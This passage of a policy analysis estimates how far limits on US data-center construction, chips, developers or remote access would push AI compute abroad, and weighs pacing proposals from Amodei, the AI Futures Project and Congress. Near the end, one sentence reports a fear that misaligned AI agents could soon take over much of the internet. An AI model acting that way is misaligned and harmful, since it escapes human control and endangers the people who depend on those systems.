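The last column divides the world's shortfall by its yearly chip output. At the end of year 2 the shortfall is 6 GW, or about five months of production. By the end of year 4 the world has as much compute as it would have had anyway, even though the United States has built 40% less.

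#### Scarce foreign power or licensed exports

Now suppose foreign hosts can find power for only 1 GW more a year than they had planned, starting in year 2. By the end of year 4 they have replaced 3 GW of the 16 GW that the United States lost, a leakage rate of 19%. The rate cannot exceed 25% while the restriction lasts. The world is 13 GW short, or about ten months behind, and falls about two months further behind every year.

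A license cap has the same effect. If the Gulf had 10 GW of spare power but Washington licensed only 1 GW of extra chips a year, the numbers would be identical.

Both examples overstate the delay because they hold chip output constant. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. If the world's total compute grows at that rate, losing half of it causes a delay of nine months, and losing 22%, as in the scarce-power example, causes a delay of about three.

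#### What happens to chip orders

The free-export example also assumes that somebody buys 6 GW of chips and leaves them in storage. At $30 billion per gigawatt of IT hardware, the equipment would cost $180 billion and lose value every month. Buyers would more likely order fewer chips, and chip designers would then book less factory capacity.

Suppose chip output falls from 15 GW to 12 GW in year 2 and recovers the next year. Foreign hosts use up the stored chips a year sooner, but they run out of displaced chips to buy. After four years they have added 13 GW instead of 16 GW, and leakage is 81%. The world is still 3 GW short, and will stay so unless factories later make more chips than they had planned. The effect would last longer if TSMC postponed a new factory, because output would be lower every year until it opened.

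Falling orders also slow the recovery after the restriction ends, because a developer that cancelled its orders has to wait for new chips, while one that stockpiled them needs only buildings and power. However, this effect depends on chips being hard to sell elsewhere. If buyers in other countries already want more chips than Nvidia can make, a US restriction just means they get their chips sooner, and Nvidia has no reason to cut production.

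#### Which example is closer to reality?

In late 2026 the situation resembles the scarce-power example in the short run and the free-export example after that. Early in the year, less than 2.5 GW of the data center capacity due in 2026 was under construction outside the United States, so foreign hosts could not take many extra chips quickly. They could build much more in two or three years, and export rules would do little to stop an American company from using the space. It can ship chips to Canada, Sweden or Malaysia without a license, and to the UAE if it is one of eight named companies.

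### Four things a limit can apply to

Governments can slow AI by limiting the land and power that data centers use, the companies that develop models, the chips, or the renting of chips over a network.

| The limit applies to | Example | Does moving servers abroad escape it? | Other ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | New York's pause | yes | another state, on-site power |
| The developer | California's SB 53 | mostly no | a company beyond the law's reach does the work |
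| The chip | US export licenses | only if the new host needs no license | smuggling, Chinese chips |
| Remote use | the November 2026 BIS rule | no | hidden customers, rentals below the threshold |

Limits on land and power are the easiest to impose, because counties and states already have the authority and voters care about electricity bills. They are also the only limits in the table that a developer can escape just by putting its servers elsewhere.

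The existing chip and remote-use controls are harder to escape, but Washington didn't design them to slow AI in general. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also committed the United States to promoting American technology worldwide. The rule is therefore not meant to stop an American developer from moving a training run from Texas to Johor. To slow everyone, a government would need a different kind of chip control, such as a cap on total sales or a condition that every buyer has to meet.

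### Do developer laws follow the servers?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where the chips are. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and training in Abu Dhabi would not release OpenAI from those duties.

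New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would therefore cover a model that OpenAI trained in the Gulf and offered to New Yorkers, but might not cover one that OpenAI trained and used only abroad.

The 10²⁶-operation threshold probably leaves a bigger gap than geography does. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, so parts of both laws could fail to cover a strong model whether it was trained in San Francisco or Riyadh. Neither law caps training or makes a company wait, so both would need stronger provisions to slow frontier AI, but their definitions of who is covered would work for a stricter law.

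The first part of the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, proposes duties for frontier developers, including tests for catastrophic risks and outside evaluation. California and New York already require safety frameworks and published test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but the company also wants regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. Quartz (2026) reports that civil penalties under the plan would depend on a company's global annual revenue. Moving servers from Virginia to Saudi Arabia would therefore not change the size of a fine.

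Congress was considering three broader proposals in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company that trained a model abroad would still need permission to sell it at home. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

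All three proposals apply to models and companies rather than data centers, so an American developer should gain little by training abroad. Whether they cover a foreign developer is less certain and depends on definitions that Congress could still change. Even a well-drafted law would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the United States.

### What the pacing proposals do about foreign compute

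The best-known call to slow down comes from AI companies' own employees. More than 1,200 of them signed a statement published on July 28, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes it as a single sentence. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical methods and oversight needed to control the speed of automated AI development.

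The statement doesn't mention data centers, chips or hosts. An international effort could cover foreign compute, but the employees left the details to others.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

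A company can't avoid such a wait by moving servers, because the rule governs what it does with its model. Likewise, under the proposed power to stop a training run, an American company ordered not to train a model would break the law by training it in Abu Dhabi.

In September Amodei had also suggested capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers to block dangerously capable models that lack matching safeguards, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). The change matters for relocation because a compute cap works only if officials can count a company's chips in every country, while a capability test needs access to the model, wherever the company trained it. Parekh adds that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not.

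Amodei addresses foreign compute mainly where Chinese developers use it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. He also backs three bills aimed at China, MATCH, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For developers elsewhere, such as Mistral or a future Emirati competitor, he relies on other governments to pass similar laws. Parekh reports that he intends the principles to apply to non-US laws too.

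Anthropic would benefit from parts of this proposal because it competes with Chinese developers. It is also not one of the eight American companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a license. The proposal should be judged on how it would work, but Anthropic's interests are a reason to check Amodei's claims about China against other sources.

#### Counting compute everywhere

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out more detailed options. One, from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including private research on making models more capable. Outside auditors with access to the companies' systems would check the split.

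The effect of the rule depends heavily on whether it counts foreign sites. Suppose a developer has 1 GW in Texas and 1 GW in Abu Dhabi. If the rule counts both sites, the developer can use 100 MW for private research. If it counts only Texas, the developer can serve customers from most of that site and use the remaining 50 MW and all of Abu Dhabi for research, a total of 1,050 MW. The rule would then slow the developer very little and reward it for building abroad.

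Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule wouldn't require anyone to count gigawatts, but auditors would have to know which models a company's researchers use at each site.

### Do limits at home send computing to worse places?

Opponents of a moratorium argue that it would move data centers without stopping them. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) predicts that even a temporary federal ban would push American companies to invest abroad. *Resolved*, a brief for student debaters on a national moratorium, argues that the paused computing would move to the Gulf, Europe, Southeast Asia and eventually orbit, at higher cost and with less security.

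A host can be less accountable to residents than Virginia is. Residents of Prince William County stopped the Digital Gateway data center project in court over a public notice, while people in Abu Dhabi have far less power to stop a campus backed by the president's brother. Gulf clusters are also exposed to attack. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* compares them to the pipelines and refineries that Iran and its proxies targeted in earlier conflicts.

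However, most of the computing would probably not go to the least accountable hosts. The Washington Times commentary gives the Nordic countries and India, all democracies, as examples. Canada is the easiest destination for an American developer, and most developers whose next steps are known stayed close to the site they lost. The opponents' argument is strongest for the largest campuses, since few countries besides the UAE are preparing a 5 GW site.

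Predictions of an exodus have also been wrong before. Around the 2024 election, Transformer quoted the researcher Tim Fist, who expected the United States to build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030, and argued that such obstacles disappear overseas. The American share of new AI compute then rose, reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, and war broke out in the Gulf.

Opponents of a moratorium sometimes claim both that it would drive computing abroad and that it would hold back AI, but these claims don't fit together well. If computing moves abroad quickly and completely, the United States loses jobs and tax revenue without holding back AI. A moratorium can hold back AI only if much of the computing doesn't move. *Resolved* concedes the point by calling a construction moratorium a brake on AI unless developers immediately build everything elsewhere.

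*Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, instead treats the American backlash and the trouble in the Gulf as signs that companies can't put off accountability indefinitely. It recommends a federal framework with AI audits and public data on electricity use.

### Is leakage a policy choice?

Supporters of limits reply that foreign data centers need American chips, so computing can move abroad only if the US government allows it. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes compute as one of the few AI inputs that are both scarce and subject to supply-chain controls.

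In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would halt new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes national safeguards. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without safeguards for AI safety, workers and the environment, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026).

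An export ban like this could make leakage negative, meaning that compute would fall by more worldwide than at home. Suppose the ban came with the restriction in the worked examples, and half of the 5 GW a year planned abroad was in countries that failed the test. If the other hosts had no spare power, world installations would fall by 6.5 GW a year instead of 4 GW, a leakage rate of −63%.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), a March Associated Press report carried by PBS, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

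#### What Washington has chosen so far

Washington could cap leakage, as supporters say, but its recent choices mostly allow it. The July 2026 rule for the UAE lets the largest American developers send as many chips there as they like. The November rule is tighter on Malaysia and its neighbors, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, the ones that a moratorium in Texas or Virginia would displace.

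Trump's plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas could reduce leakage, the shift of blocked projects to other countries. The plan is meant to bring construction home, not to slow AI. But if it took effect while US states kept blocking sites, developers would have fewer places to build, and total construction worldwide would fall.

#### How long American chips stay essential

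The supporters' argument also depends on Chinese chips staying scarce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates how much more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use under two scenarios. In one, Trump sells China more access to American computing, and in the other, Washington enforces strict controls on smuggling, remote access and H200 sales.

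| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, if China makes few chips | Lead in 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access for China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the strict scenario, Chinese chip production makes more difference by 2030 than American policy does, reducing the lead over China from 17 times to 5. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two scenarios because the White House is divided and worries about Chinese retaliation.

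These leads give a rough estimate of how long the United States could wait before China caught up. If the United States added no compute and China's doubled every nine months, a twelvefold lead would last about 32 months and a threefold lead about 14. Both figures are on the high side, since Chinese developers can catch up in model quality before they catch up in chips. Even so, on these estimates, strict controls would leave time for a real slowdown.

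Hosts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia would have a harder time replacing Nvidia's chips than China would. Chinese factories can't yet meet demand at home, so they have little to spare for a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If China produces many more chips by 2030, American control over other hosts will weaken too. Opponents of strict export controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed this up by giving China a reason to become self-reliant.

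Smuggling also limits how well chip controls work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips had reached China through gray markets since October 2022. Banning chip exports to a list of host countries would give smugglers many more customers.

#### The trouble with coordination

Washington can't enforce a worldwide limit on chips alone. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and much of its equipment comes from other countries. Those governments have gone along with export controls on China, but they might not accept a ban on sales to friendly countries that Washington considers too lax about worker protection.

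China is the bigger problem, because the policy that lets the United States slow down also makes Chinese cooperation less likely. According to Rhodium Group, people who share Amodei's view of the danger think the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down at the same time. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that cooperation with China will eventually be necessary while calling for restrictions on its chips, computing power and models.

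Lifland and colleagues think American limits would help even without an agreement. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and they may also steal algorithms and weights. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. This reasoning applies to limits on model capabilities, but a construction limit that sends clusters abroad could instead help Chinese companies, because each additional site that runs a frontier model is another place to steal it from.

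### Is a short delay worth having?

Some supporters of limits would accept a high leakage rate if the limits still delayed frontier AI somewhat. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to make them safer. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

A restriction on construction would delay frontier AI by much less than a year or two. In the free-export example, where American building falls by 40%, the world's compute is never more than five months behind schedule. Frontier AI would slow by less than total compute does. At the end of year 2, the world has 20% less new compute than it would have had. If the leading developers lost the same share of their research compute, Ryan Greenblatt's formula implies that their software progress would run at 90% of its usual speed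 (0.8^0.45). They could probably avoid even that slowdown by outbidding other customers for chips.

The delay would also come late, because most sites blocked in the summer of 2026 were at least a year from opening. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. A construction limit can do almost nothing about a danger that close, while a waiting period for developers could apply as soon as a law passed.

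Higher costs would slow frontier AI even less. A foreign site costs within a few percent of an American one, so moving barely changes a developer's costs. Staying and building off-grid solar in West Texas might raise its yearly cost by about 20%. Companies have kept buying chips as prices have risen, which suggests that many would also pay more for power. The extra expense would deter companies that rely on borrowed money, such as CoreWeave, more than it would deter frontier developers.

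A delay is also more useful if developers have to spend it improving their safeguards. Amodei's plan would require them to show that their safeguards had caught up before they went further. A county moratorium has no such requirement, and a company waiting for a grid connection can spend those months making its existing chips more productive. A construction pause could still help indirectly if it gave Congress time to pass a law that applies to developers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez intend their pause to work this way, since it would end once the safeguards were in place.

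### Does relocation make a later agreement harder?

A temporary delay can leave a lasting change in where the chips are. In the free-export example, the restriction raises foreign hosts' share of the 60 GW built over four years from 20 GW (33%) to 36 GW (60%). The world total by then is the same with or without the restriction, but a government that later wants to limit frontier AI has to deal with many more chips outside the United States.

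The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it. Each large new host adds another government that has to agree, and that government will have spent billions on power plants and substations that earn money only while the chips run. It could ask for a lot in return or refuse. Inspectors would also need permission to enter each foreign site.

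Even a host with relatively few chips could weaken an agreement to slow frontier AI. The 35,000 chips that Humain has permission to buy could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so an agreement that left out Saudi Arabia would leave room for repeated frontier-scale runs. Countries outside an agreement would also attract developers who wanted to avoid it, and these customers would be worth more to the remaining countries as others signed.

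The problem is smaller where an American company operates the cluster. The US government can order Microsoft or Oracle to obey a limit in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's agreement, although the UAE could stop inspectors from checking. American influence is weaker over clusters that a host government owns and runs. If Emirati government agencies, which need no chip license, build their own frontier clusters, a later agreement would have to include the UAE.
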